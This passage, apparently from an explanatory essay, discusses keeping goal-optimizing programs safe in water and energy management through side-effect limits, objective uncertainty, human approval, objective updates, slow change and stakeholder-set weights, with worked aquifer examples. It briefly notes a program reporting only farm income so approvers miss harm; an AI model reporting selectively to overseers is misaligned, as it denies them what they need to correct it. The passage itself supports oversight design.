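If designers can't list everything that matters, they could require the program to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that improving a suitably chosen proxy then also improves true utility. But this is hard to do when managing water, because almost any release or withdrawal affects something outside the objective.

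Designers can also make the program uncertain about its objective. In the aquifer example, let the harm be either 0.1d² or 0.9d², with equal probability. If the program acts on the average, it lowers the water table by 10 metres, for an expected total of 60. If it first asks people which case is true, it chooses 30 metres in the mild case, worth 180, and 6 metres in the severe case, worth 36. The expected total rises by 48, to 108. A program that maximises the expected total would therefore ask if doing so reduced the total by less than 48. But this works only for the possibilities the designers thought of. If none of them includes sinking ground, the program's calculation would not lead it to ask about that.

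Human approval can catch mistakes that the designers didn't foresee, but it takes time, as Google's operators found with the cooling recommendations. Designers could instead require approval only for decisions that are large or hard to reverse. The people approving those decisions would still need independent measurements, because if the program reports only farm income, they have no reason to refuse a deeper well.

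People can also change the objective as conditions change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this guarantees improvement if the program doesn't waste resources and the person, at each update, chooses the attributes where a little more of the scarce resource would add the most utility. In the river example, when the farms have all the water, the next unit is worth more to the wetland than to either farm. If the authority could choose only one goal, it should pick the wetland, then change the objective once the marginal values are equal.

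The program must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. Suppose the water table is already at the best depth of 10 metres and the authority checks it every six months. If the program lowers it by a metre a month, it will be at 16 metres by the next reading, and the region's total will have dropped from 60 to 38. With a limit of a quarter of a metre a month, the total would drop only to about 59.

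The people affected should help set the weights, because no calculation can determine how much comfort a household should give up. Most people couldn't say whether w should be 0.4 or 2, but they could choose between outcomes. In the comfort study, a household with an MPC controller could choose between using 415 kWh with 6.5 kelvin-hours of discomfort and using 442 kWh with 4.3.

Choosing weights for a whole community is harder. People may exaggerate their needs, as farmer B did. If new homes outnumber old ones, a majority could vote for the plan that leaves old homes without power. The operator might therefore have to guarantee every home a minimum supply, regardless of the vote. People downstream in another region, and people who will need the aquifer in fifty years, usually have no vote. Somebody has to represent them, or the law has to reserve water for them.
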